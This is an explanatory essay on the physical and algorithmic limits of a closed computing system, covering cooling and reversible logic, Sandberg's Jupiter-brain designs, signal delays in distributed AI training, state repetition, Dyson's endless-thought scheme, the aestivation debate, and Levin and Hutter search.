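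A bounded system can only make better use of the matter it has, not acquire a billion times more. If it already fills the 470-kilometre sphere, its surface can cool either a thousandth of the matter running at full speed or all of it running at 3 per cent of full speed. Running all of it slowly yields about 32 times as much computation. Slowing down further would reduce the total, because no idle matter would be left to switch on.

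Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, found a general form of this rule for machines that can exchange only limited power through each square metre of surface. If a machine erases information at every step, its total speed grows in proportion to its surface area A. A reversible machine's total speed grows as √(AV), where V is its volume. For a sphere of radius R, these speeds grow as R² and R^2.5, so doubling the radius multiplies them by 4 and about 5.7 respectively. The reversible machine's advantage disappears at very small sizes, where surface area is large relative to volume, and gravity reduces it at astronomical sizes.

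Cutting one sphere into a thousand equal, well-separated spheres multiplies the total surface area by ten. By the same rule, an irreversible machine could then run ten times as fast and a reversible one about 3.2 times as fast, but messages between the pieces would have to travel farther.

A system can also stay in one piece and pump coolant from its interior to large radiators outside. In this case it loses volume to pipes, because the pipes at any distance from the centre have to carry all the heat produced closer in. If V(R) is the volume of computing matter within radius R, and each square metre of pipe carries X watts, then

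V′(R) = 4πR² − PV/X

In a large sphere, V approaches 4πR²X/P, which is as much computing matter as a shell of thickness X/P would hold, however big the sphere is. Sandberg's example is a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, made of the same quantum-dot logic, with coolant that carries 100,000 watts per square metre. At full speed, X/P is 1.6 metres, so only about 0.5 per cent of the sphere can compute, and the rest is plumbing. (The essay gives 0.1 per cent, which does not follow from its formula.) At 3 per cent of full speed, 86 per cent of the sphere can compute, and the total output is between five and six times higher. But in a sphere with a radius of 1,000 kilometres, only 0.5 per cent could compute even at the lower speed.

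### Links take up room and power

Bandwidth, the number of bits a link can carry per second, also has physical limits. Sandberg's 1999 paper gives a maximum for light travelling between a transmitter and a receiver. This maximum is proportional to the transmitter's power raised to the exponent 3/4, so carrying ten times as many bits per second takes about 22 times the power. With one watt and two one-square-metre antennas a metre apart, the maximum is 1.6 × 10^21 bits per second. For antennas of fixed size, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance between them.

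More links provide more bandwidth, but they occupy space. The number of nodes that fit in a sphere of radius R grows as R³, so the number of links needed to connect every pair would grow as R⁶, and no large system could be built that way. Even in ordinary chips, according to Markov, wires account for most of the volume and most of the delay. Making a wire thinner raises its resistance, which slows the signal. In the fast chips of 2014, between 50 and 80 per cent of the gates were repeaters that only passed signals along.

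### Zeus, a planet made mostly of cable

Sandberg's paper includes a design for a Jupiter brain called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in their one-picosecond cycle, so each node has an S of 1. Every node has 100 links, most of them to neighbours and one in a hundred to a distant part of the sphere. Each link joins two nodes, so there is one long link for every two nodes.

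The average long link is 1.33 times the radius, or 12,000 kilometres, and has a cross-section of 10^-14 square metres. Its volume is therefore 1.2 × 10^-7 cubic metres, and each node's share is half of that, or 6 × 10^-8 cubic metres. A node takes up 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres, so the links fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. All the computing happens in a surface layer about 1,350 metres thick.

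These figures are consistent with the paper's assumptions, but its count of nodes is not. The paper gives 5 × 10^37 nodes, but dividing the sphere's volume by the volume of one node and its share of the links gives about 5 × 10^28. The number of links is too high by the same factor of a billion. If each node performed one operation per picosecond, Zeus would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations a second instead of the 10^49 in the paper.

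A larger Zeus would not have a thicker layer of nodes. The longer links would use up all the extra volume, so the number of nodes would grow only in proportion to the surface area. Reducing the number of long links would help much more. If only one link in a thousand were long, the layer would be ten times as thick and hold ten times as many nodes. To fill half the sphere with nodes, the designers could allow only one long link for roughly every 4,400 nodes.

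Zeus can also use very little power, because its surface, at 4 K in surroundings at 3 K, can shed only about 10^10 watts. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. With the corrected count, it could erase only one bit for every 200 million operations, so nearly all its logic would have to be reversible. Sending a bit over a link takes a signal energy of at least kT, where T is the link's noise temperature, here 4 K. If all of that energy became heat, the power limit would allow each link only about 70 bits a second. Sandberg expects the real loss to be a few orders of magnitude smaller, because the system could recirculate much of the signal energy.

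In Zeus, a message between distant nodes takes about 0.04 seconds, or 40 billion node cycles. Uranos, another of Sandberg's designs, has better cooling but much longer delays. It is a swarm of separate structures orbiting a sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It contains about 17 times as much matter as Zeus but can erase about 3 × 10^13 times as many bits a second, mainly because its surface is much larger and warmer and it has a star to power it. Messages between its distant nodes take 660 seconds on average.

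### Fast parts under a slow whole

A closed system can still improve its layout, since that requires neither new matter nor new data. It can divide itself into small groups of components that synchronise often, then combine these into successively larger groups that exchange results less often, up to the whole system. If signals travel at light speed, a group with a radius of 15 centimetres can synchronise every nanosecond, one of 150 metres every microsecond, and one of 150 kilometres every millisecond. Sandberg points out that the human brain works similarly. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower high-level systems intervene when needed.

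The system can also store data next to the processors that use it most, and keep copies of anything that many regions need. In a bounded system, each copy takes up memory that could have held something else. Any change to the original has to reach every copy, and until it does, some regions work from an outdated version.

Data centres already have layers of faster and slower links. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in linking AI chips closely. The company's data centre near Atlanta puts up to 72 chips in a rack, with links of 1.8 terabytes a second inside the rack and 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Longer fibre lines connect the data centre to other sites. Liquid cooling allows about 140 kilowatts per rack, and a second storey shortens the cables. But Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the denser building made it harder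 to find room for the cables and coolant pipes.

DiLoCo is a method for training one AI model at several loosely coupled sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the total change to a hub. The hub combines the changes from all the sites and returns an updated model. Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the number of exchanges a hundredfold. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that more steps between exchanges lead to a worse model, because the copies drift further apart.

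Copies of a model can drift apart even when they exchange results regularly. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that trained a small neural network over long fibre links and rounded every number they exchanged to 4 bits. The network's error was 1.8 per cent higher than with perfect links after 40 rounds, and 86 per cent higher after 640. The extra error disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded updates to its own copy. Random transmission errors are harder to fix because they differ from site to site, so the sites still occasionally needed an exact copy of the model.

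Loose coupling also limits the damage from breakdowns. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) models a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so that one fails every 13 seconds. When all the chips train in step and the system drops failed groups, it spends 40 per cent of its time on useful work. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that do not wait for each other raises this to 86 per cent, but the groups no longer all have the same version of the model. In smaller real training runs, the resulting models performed about as well as those trained in step.

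Another reason to keep the parts of a slow reversible machine independent is that exchanging data takes them much longer than computing alone. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), Earley considers parts driven by so little energy that they drift back and forth through their computations, with only a slight bias b towards going forward. A part working alone makes progress at a rate proportional to b. Two parts that need to exchange data must both reach the right step at the same moment. Neither can wait for the other, because discarding the record of how long it waited would erase information. Exchanges therefore happen at a rate proportional to b². If b is one thousandth, a net step forward takes about a thousand moves and an exchange about a million.

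Since b falls as 1/√R, communication slows faster than computation as the machine grows. Earley proposes letting only a small share of the parts communicate at any time and giving them more of the available energy. Long links would then need to be rare even if they took up no space.

However the system is laid out, it cannot quickly make a decision that depends on information from every part of it. In the 6,000-kilometre planet, signals from the surface take 0.02 seconds to reach the centre, and the decision takes another 0.02 seconds to return. A region can act sooner only if it relies on local information or on shared rules set in advance.

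The same problem arises in any task whose steps depend on one another. In AI training, each layer of a network needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch of data needs the model as updated by the previous batch. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that, in a three-month training run with the chips and methods of the time, moving data would begin to leave chips idle above about 10^28 operations. Above about 10^31, delays would make the run infeasible however many chips it used. Larger batches and networks with fewer, wider layers would raise these limits by letting more of the work happen at once, but according to the paper, both may be hard to achieve.

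### One mind or many

Whether a very large computer can be one mind depends on how long signals take to cross it compared with how long its thoughts take. Human minds act as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. A software mind running at that pace could, by Sandberg's estimate, extend over about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down, so a planet-sized computer could hold a single mind. For a mind a million times faster, the limit would be 30 metres. A planet-sized computer could hold a huge number of these faster minds, but a message from one side to the other would take about 11 hours by their clocks.

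Slowing down to reduce heat makes a body of fixed size more unified, because the regions that can stay in step become larger and fewer. If the body uses the reduction in heat to grow, it becomes less unified. In Sandberg's example, a body running at 3 per cent speed can be a thousand times wider, but the regions that stay in step become only 32 times wider, so there are about 32,000 times as many of them.

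Sandberg conjectures that a mind with many more levels than ours could tolerate long internal delays and still be unified at the top level. The evidence is that people experience themselves as one mind even though their conscious awareness lags behind much of what their brains do. Some still do after surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. However, this evidence only concerns how a mind seems to itself, and a system can seem unified while its regions hold different information. Sandberg leaves open whether a Jupiter brain would be a single gigantic intellect or a society of minds.

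When the system changes its own programs, a region could write and test a new version in microseconds, but spreading it across the planet would take up to 0.04 seconds. If the regions kept rewriting themselves faster than that, they would soon be running different programs. Unless the system slowed these changes down, it would become a society of separate systems rather than a single one.

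## How long the system can run before energy runs out or states repeat

A bounded system has a finite number of states. If it ran forever, it would eventually return to one of them, and a deterministic system would then repeat the same sequence of states. For all but the tiniest memories, usable energy sets an earlier limit, because the number of states doubles with every extra bit of memory, while the energy in a system grows only in proportion to its mass.

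### Why a finite machine repeats itself

If N bits describe everything that affects what a machine does next, including its program and any internal clock, the machine has at most 2^N possible states. After 2^N steps, it has gone through a sequence of 2^N + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one state must have repeated. If the machine is deterministic, each state has exactly one successor, so whatever followed the repeated state the first time follows it again, and the machine is in a loop it cannot leave.

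A machine with three bits has eight states. It might go from 000 to 011, then to 101, then to 110 and back to 011. It then repeats the last three states forever and never reaches four of the eight. Both 000 and 110 lead to 011, so this machine erases information. In a reversible machine, no state has two predecessors, so the machine always returns to its starting state.

In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler discusses the Eternal Return, an old doctrine that all events repeat in exact detail without end. In classical mechanics and non-relativistic quantum mechanics, theorems show that a system that stays finite must keep returning to earlier states. Tipler argues that the universe as a whole avoids this repetition because general relativity and quantum gravity do not let it stay finite, but this exception does not apply to a bounded system.

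Tipler considers endless repetition a horror that would make existence pointless. The philosopher John Leslie disagreed in a 1995 review of the book for the London Review of Books. He argued that a pleasure is just as good the second time if it is exactly like the first, and that nobody in the loop could grow bored, because boredom would make the experience different. Leslie conceded that endless progress could be much better. A loop rules out such progress because the system's performance may rise and fall within each round but can never exceed the best level it reached in the first.

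A system needs at least log₂ t bits to distinguish t moments, because it has to be in a different state at each one. Sandberg's example is a counter that goes up by one at every tick. A 59-bit counter could number every second since the Big Bang, and each extra bit would double the time it could cover. A system that never repeats a state therefore needs memory that grows without limit, although very slowly.

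A counter guarantees only that the states differ. If a machine runs a counter alongside a program stuck in a three-step loop, the machine's overall state does not repeat until the counter overflows, but the machine does nothing new in that time.

### What internal randomness changes

If the machine contains a source of noise, a state can have several possible successors, so the machine can return to an old state without repeating what came next. A theorem prover, for example, may try a different approach the second time. Like a series of tosses of a two-sided coin, the sequence of states need never settle into a repeating pattern.

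Noise does not add states, so the machine still cannot hold a proof, program or memory that is too long for N bits. If it can get from every state to every other, then over unlimited time it will almost certainly visit each one infinitely often, including those in which it has lost everything it learned. If it can always reach a state with no way out, such as one in which it has overwritten its own program with zeros, it will eventually enter one and stay there. The machine also cannot keep a full record of its history, so it cannot check whether what it is doing is new.

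Randomness usually makes a state repeat sooner. If each step led to a randomly chosen state, the first repeat would come after about 1.25 × 2^(N/2) steps on average, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. A deterministic machine repeats just as early if its rule assigns each state a randomly chosen successor. Only a machine designed to visit every state, such as a counter, runs for the full 2^N steps before repeating a state.

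### How soon repetition comes

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer can enter at most 5.4 × 10^50 new states a second. Jordan's method of exceeding this limit does not help here, because it works by avoiding distinguishable states. At this rate, a 200-bit counter would take about 94 years to run through all its states. A 250-bit counter would take about 10^17 years, nearly eight million times the age of the universe. A 250-bit machine with a randomly chosen update rule would typically repeat a state within about 10^-13 seconds, but a 500-bit one would typically take about 10^17 years.

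A kilogram of ordinary matter could store about 10^25 bits. The number of possible states would then be about 3 × 10^24 digits long. Passing through them all at 10^50 states a second instead of one a second would shorten the number of seconds needed by only 50 digits.

A system that ran forever would certainly repeat a state, but its energy would run out far sooner unless its memory were tiny or its program fell into a short loop. Even if the system could turn a kilogram of matter entirely into energy, that would be enough for only about 3 × 10^37 bit erasures at 300 K. A memory of 125 bits has more states than that. If the system computes reversibly and erases a bit only to correct one error in every 3 × 10^16 operations, its memory would need 180 bits, or about 23 characters of text, to have more states than the number of operations it could perform.

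### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, and that an exact copy at a lower temperature would have the same thoughts more slowly. A mind that has one thought a second at 300 K would have one every 100 seconds at 3 K. Each thought would produce the same amount of entropy, but at a hundredth of the temperature, so it would need a hundredth of the energy. The mind's power use is therefore proportional to the square of its temperature.

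Cooling alone is not enough, because below a certain temperature the mind could no longer radiate heat as fast as thinking produces it. At low temperatures, the power that a fixed number of electrons can radiate falls as T³, faster than the mind's heat production falls. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators keep working.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out the mathematics. Let the temperature fall as t^(-p), and let the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to the temperature. Then

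total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(-2p) dt

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(-3p) dt

The first integral grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and the second stays finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p between these values gives infinitely many thoughts for a finite amount of energy. Dyson chose 3/8, for which the number of thoughts grows as t^(1/4), so it doubles each time t increases 16-fold. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun radiates in about eight hours.

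### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Dyson's plan needs surroundings that cool without end. Krauss and Starkman pointed out in 2000 that an accelerating universe does not provide them. If the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, every observer has a horizon from beyond which no signal can ever arrive, and faint radiation fills space at a fixed temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. A system cannot cool below this temperature without using energy for refrigeration, so each thought uses a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. The radiation cannot serve as a power source, because cooling a body so that the radiation can warm it takes more energy than the warming returns.

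*The Beginning and the End* (2013) also concludes that Dyson's plan fails if the acceleration continues, and cites Dyson's 2004 writing on this. The outcome depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that dark energy may change over time and that at most one of the competing models can be right, although life eventually ends in most of them.

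The same expansion would eventually cut off a civilisation's supply of new data about the wider universe. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, light from beyond our local supercluster of galaxies will arrive with its wavelength stretched by a factor of more than 5,000. In a little over two trillion years the factor will exceed 10^53, so even gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon.

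Some of their objections apply to any universe that expands forever. A system that draws its power from outside cannot do so indefinitely, because matter and radiation thin out faster than any collector can expand to gather them. A hibernating mind also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it.

Reversible computing does not avoid the energy problem, because even a reversible machine has to erase data once its memory is full. Krauss and Starkman argue that each erasure releases heat and leaves the system in a lower energy state, so erasing forever would require infinitely many successively lower states. A finite system doesn't have these, so it could compute forever only by rearranging the same data, and its states would eventually repeat, as in the Eternal Return.

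### An expanding cloud as an escape

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted the argument about energy states for digital systems and for any system that stores information in a fixed volume. In such a system, a gap separates the lowest energy level from the next. Once the temperature falls far below that gap, the system can no longer absorb or emit energy, and it freezes.

Dyson's counterexample was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the cloud's size to the power 3/2. A cloud 100 times as wide would give each grain 1,000 times as many states. Because its energy levels have no fixed gap between them, the cloud would not freeze. Dyson concluded that both sides could be right,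 because they assumed different things about what life is.

Krauss and Starkman's assumption is the relevant one for a bounded system. A fixed volume limits memory even if information is stored in continuous quantities, such as the position of a grain, because the Bekenstein bound also applies to analog memory, as Sandberg notes. Krauss and Starkman's limit is very distant, however, since they estimate that the available energy could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years.

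### Whether to wait for a colder universe

By Landauer's principle, a finite energy supply is enough to erase more bits at a lower temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations may be "aestivating" (sleeping through a hot season) until the universe cools, which might explain why we see no aliens. The background radiation should cool from about 2.7 K to its minimum in a little over a trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it could now.

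The ratio of the two temperatures is about 10^30, but the computer gets the full benefit only if it runs at the floor temperature, and its own heat makes that very difficult. In the paper's main example, a civilisation spreads over a sphere with a radius of about 160 million light-years. Using just one watt would keep the whole sphere at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, which is 10^19 times the floor temperature. The table gives three ways of using the same store of energy, which comes from the ordinary matter of a supercluster.

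| Working temperature | Time until the energy runs out | Bits erased | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 2.5 × 10^90 | 360,000 times |
| 10^-8 K | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 2 × 10^93 | 270 million times |
| about 10^-30 K | about 10^132 years | 10^115 | about 10^30 times |

The first case is for a civilisation that has to finish before its protons decay, if they do. The paper gives 10^80 erasures for this case, but its own figures for power, temperature and time lead to 2.5 × 10^90. In the last case, the system needs about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider a temperature of 10^-8 K more realistic. Cooling further does not reduce errors, because below that temperature most of them come from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through energy barriers without help from heat. A gain of hundreds of millions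 is therefore easier to defend than one of 10^30. Even 10^115 erasures are fewer than the possible states of a 383-bit memory.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, deny that a civilisation needs to wait. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The entropy from erasure can go into any matter that has not yet reached its maximum entropy, whereas the case for waiting assumes that it all has to go into the background radiation.

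For example, an engine could run between two one-kilogram blocks of rock, one at 600 K and the other at 300 K, each with a heat capacity C of 1,000 joules per kelvin. The engine can power a device that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler block. When both blocks have reached 450 K, their total entropy has risen by C ln(450²/(600 × 300)), or about 118 joules per kelvin, which is enough for the device to have erased 1.2 × 10^25 bits. No energy has gone from the blocks into the background, so the system has lost nothing by erasing the bits early.

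Waiting pays only after such internal differences have gone. If everything the system controls is at one temperature T_R, and the background is at a lower temperature T, the number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For one block at 300 K, this gives about 10^28 bits with the background at 3 K and about 1,000 times as many at 0.003 K. A system that cools its block to 3 K now gains almost nothing more by then following the background down in tiny steps, because halving the size of the steps doubles their number but cuts the erasures in each to a quarter, which halves the total. Bennett and colleagues add that a civilisation could postpone even this wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using it as a new store for entropy. They expect the civilisation to have a reason to wait only once it has controlled and used up all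 the matter within reach.

As Sandberg and colleagues argue, a system loses most of its potential computing if it releases its heat into today's sky. But Bennett and colleagues are right that it can do some computing without this loss while it waits for the sky to cool. The amount depends on how much entropy its matter can absorb. A bounded system cannot acquire more matter, and Lloyd calculated that a kilogram confined to a litre holds at most 2.1 × 10^31 bits, at a temperature that no solid could survive. If the same kilogram could turn its mass into energy and use it at 10^-8 K, it could erase about 10^48 bits. Nearly all of a compact system's potential erasures would therefore come after the sky cools.

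A system cannot save energy indefinitely by running ever more slowly. As in an adiabatic circuit, the waste from each operation is inversely proportional to the time τ it takes. But Bennett and colleagues point out that errors may occur at a constant rate, in which case correcting them adds entropy in proportion to τ. If these two contributions are a/τ and rτ, their total is lowest when τ = √(a/r), and running any slower uses more of the system's negentropy for the same work. Slowing down further helps only if errors also become rarer, and cooling no longer makes them rarer once tunnelling causes most of them.

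## How much better algorithms can do on fixed hardware

A system that has reached its limits on speed, memory and energy can still improve by rewriting its programs to take fewer steps. The gain can be enormous, but for some tasks mathematicians have proved that any program needs at least a certain number of steps.

### A large gain and a proved floor

A simple way to sort a list is to look through it for the smallest item, put that item first, and repeat with the rest. For a million items, this takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons. Merge sort divides the list into halves, sorts each half by merge sort, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It needs at most 18.95 million comparisons, about 26,000 times fewer on the same machine.

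Among programs that sort by comparing items, merge sort leaves almost no room for improvement. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so a program sometimes needs a third. For a million items, the worst case requires at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.49 million, comparisons, so no such program can reduce merge sort's worst case by more than 2.4 per cent.

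This floor applies only to programs that learn about the items by comparing them. If the items are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program can read the list once, count how often each number occurs, and write the numbers out in order without comparing them. It still has to read all million items. A rewritten program can therefore get below a floor by using a fact about the data that the proof did not assume, but another floor then applies. For many practical tasks, nobody has proved a floor close to what the best known method achieves, so how much they can still improve is unknown.

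### Why a best program exists

A machine with N bits of memory, including the bits that hold its program, can start in at most 2^N states, so it can run only finitely many programs. For a given task with finitely many inputs and a given measure, such as the fewest steps on average with no wrong answers, at least one of these programs is best. A different program may be best by another measure, since the one with the best average may be slow in its worst case.

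Programs can play simple games perfectly. Hutter notes that a program can easily learn an optimal strategy for tic-tac-toe, and Yampolskiy gives checkers as a larger game that is already solved. No program can yet play perfect chess, because the search would take too long.

Finding the best program by trying them all is just as hopeless. At Lloyd's speed ceiling, a kilogram of matter could have performed about 2^227 operations since the Big Bang. Even if each test took one operation, it could not have tested all programs longer than 227 bits, or about 28 characters. The tester must also detect programs that never finish. It can do this by running two copies of a program, one at double speed, because the copies will eventually be in the same state if the program is in a loop. But two copies need twice the memory, so this method only works for programs that use less than half of the machine's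 memory.

A system that improves its code step by step may also stop far short of the best program. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler (a program that rewrites other programs to run faster) applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gains would stop, leaving it about 24 per cent faster than at the start. The compiler would have reached the limit of its own methods, though a different design might still be many times faster.

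### Levin search

Leonid Levin devised a way to search for programs that requires no advance knowledge of what a good program looks like. It works for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where the check is to multiply the proposed factors. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that runs in phases. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs from the beginning for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. The search checks each answer and stops at the first correct one. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, not counting the work of switching between programs.

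Suppose a 100-bit program can solve the problem and check its answer in 2^20 steps, or about a million. It gets two steps in phase 101 and 1,024 in phase 110, and it finishes in phase 120. That phase can take 2^120 steps in total, or about 1.3 × 10^36, which is 2^100 steps for every step of the successful program. A computer that performs a billion steps a second could run the program in about a millisecond, but phase 120 could take about 4 × 10^19 years.

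Better hardware helps only with very short programs. A kilogram of ordinary matter running at its limit of 10^40 operations a second could complete phase 120 in about a tenth of a millisecond. If it erased one bit per step at 300 K, it would release 4 × 10^15 joules, so nearly all the steps would have to be reversible. Each extra bit of program length doubles the time, so the same machine would need about 5 × 10^12 years for a 200-bit program, which is only about 25 characters long.

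A closed system needs to run such a search only once per type of problem, because it can store the successful program and try it first the next time.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search has two drawbacks. Its overhead multiplies the running time, and the method is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as computing it. Hutter's algorithm avoids both for problems with an exact formal specification, which he calls well-defined. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that the algorithm's main idea is to search through proofs instead of programs.

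The algorithm starts from any specification of the problem, such as a slow program known to solve it. It then runs three processes side by side:

1. The first gets 10 per cent of the machine's time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same result as the specification and never takes longer than a certain time bound t. It adds each such program to a list, along with its bound.
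2. The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates what the bounds on the list come to for the input at hand, and selects the program with the lowest.
3. The third has the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the selected program for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. At each restart it changes to a faster program if the second process has selected one. When a program finishes, the third process prints the answer and stops everything.

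For an input x, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on the program and its proof but not on x. The 5 comes from the restarts. The final run may have an allowance of up to twice t(x), and the earlier runs together may have used as much again, which makes 4t(x). Since the third process has only 80 per cent of the machine, this takes 5t(x).

Hutter applies the algorithm to multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a constant multiple of n^2.81. In 2002, nobody knew of a method that takes a constant multiple of n² log n. If such a method exists, and someone could in principle prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm would come within about a factor of 5 of its speed on large enough matrices, even if nobody had discovered it.

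"Large enough" is a demanding condition, because the added term c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps, where L is the length of the proof in bits and a further constant has been set to 1. Even for an unusually short proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is about 10^309 steps, which would take around 5 × 10^250 years at Lloyd's ceiling. Jürgen Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter later reduced the factor of 5 to barely more than 1, but this does not remove the added term. Schmidhuber points out that constants above 2^500 have no meaning in this universe, and that a constant factor can still matter, as it does to the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final.

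Hutter's algorithm is a short program, consisting of the specification and a fixed amount of extra code. So for large inputs, the fastest provable program is also among the shortest, apart from the factor of 5. Longer programs can save only a fixed number of steps, but that number can exceed all the steps a bounded system will ever perform. It therefore makes sense to fill such a system's memory with long, specialised programs, because each one replaces a search the system could never finish.

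### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's result seems to conflict with a theorem of Manuel Blum. Blum showed how to construct problems for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one, without end. The speedup at each stage can be as large as one likes. If each new program needs only the logarithm of the previous number of steps, a computation of 2^1000 steps shrinks to 1,000 and then to about 10. Each new program may be slower than the previous one on a finite number of inputs.

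As Hutter explains, the programs in such a sequence get longer, and no program can generate the whole sequence. His algorithm avoids the problem by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time bound. It competes with the fastest program that can be proved correct, but there may be faster programs that have no such proof.

Blum's theorem no longer guarantees endless speedup on a finite machine. The programs in the sequence eventually become too large for memory, and some may be faster than their predecessors only on inputs that are also too long to store. Among the programs that do fit, one is the fastest. Hutter's bound still holds but is useless, because the constant c exceeds the number of steps available. Levin search remains somewhat useful for very short programs. The lower bound for comparison sorting still applies in full, since it holds for a list of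 any length.

Memory can also replace computing time in a way that theorems about ever larger inputs do not capture. A memory of 10^25 bits could hold the answer to every yes-or-no question of at most 82 bits in some formal language. The system could then look up any of these answers, however hard the question was. But it would first have to compute nearly 10^25 answers, and allowing two more bits per question would make the table too large.

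### An estimate of the remaining room

Unlike a universal search, which tries programs blindly, a skilled engineer tries only the promising ones. In February 2025, Forethought compared the training of AI models with human learning to gauge how far engineering could improve AI software. It estimated that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10^13. Effective compute is the amount of computing that the old software would need to match the new software's results.

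Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, which is about 30 years of brain activity at 10^15 operations a second, the lower end of the range that Hutter cites. It guessed that training GPT-6, a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29 operations, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the trained model's computations were about as useful as a human brain's, its training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's.

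The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Evolution also produced the brain by blind search, under biological constraints. For these reasons, Forethought adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

One of these assumptions can now be checked, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data. This is the highest estimate in Epoch's database but about a hundredth of Forethought's guess.

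| | Forethought, February 2025 | With the estimate for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime learning | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Training of GPT-6 | 10^29 operations | 9.4 × 10^26 operations |
| Gap between the two | 5 orders of magnitude | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Further gains beyond the brain | 4 to 12 | 4 to 12 |
| Total | 9 to 17, midpoint 13 | 7 to 15, midpoint 11 |

The pattern behind the guess had already broken. GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. A total of 10^29 operations was also hard to reach. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Epoch's Lee (2025) expected that a single Microsoft site could do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations,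 so at 225 runs a month, the full site would need about 22 months to reach 10^29. A larger model than Astra may exist, since about half the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest, have no figure for training compute.

The room for improvement may originally have been larger than the lower figure. If Astra is as capable as Forethought expected a model trained with 10^29 operations to be, better software has already provided two of the 13 orders of magnitude. If Astra is less capable, matching a person would take more training than Astra had, and the gap is wider than three orders of magnitude.

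The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson says he interviewed various people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. He calls these limits "especially speculative" and agrees that the range should be much wider. They are informed guesses about what engineers might find, whereas Landauer's limit and the lower bound for sorting follow from proofs.

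Some of the estimated gain also comes from better training data. A closed system can select the best of its data, put it in a better order, and write itself exercises, but it cannot collect new data, so it may be unable to get the full gain in subjects its data barely covers.

A large computer could not use the full gain for speed alone. If it could, software 10^13 times as efficient would cut a training run that now takes a year to about 3 microseconds on the same machine. Light travels less than a kilometre in that time, and training consists of many steps that depend on one another. Signal delays would make the run take much longer than 3 microseconds, so much of the gain would have to go to training bigger models or more of them.

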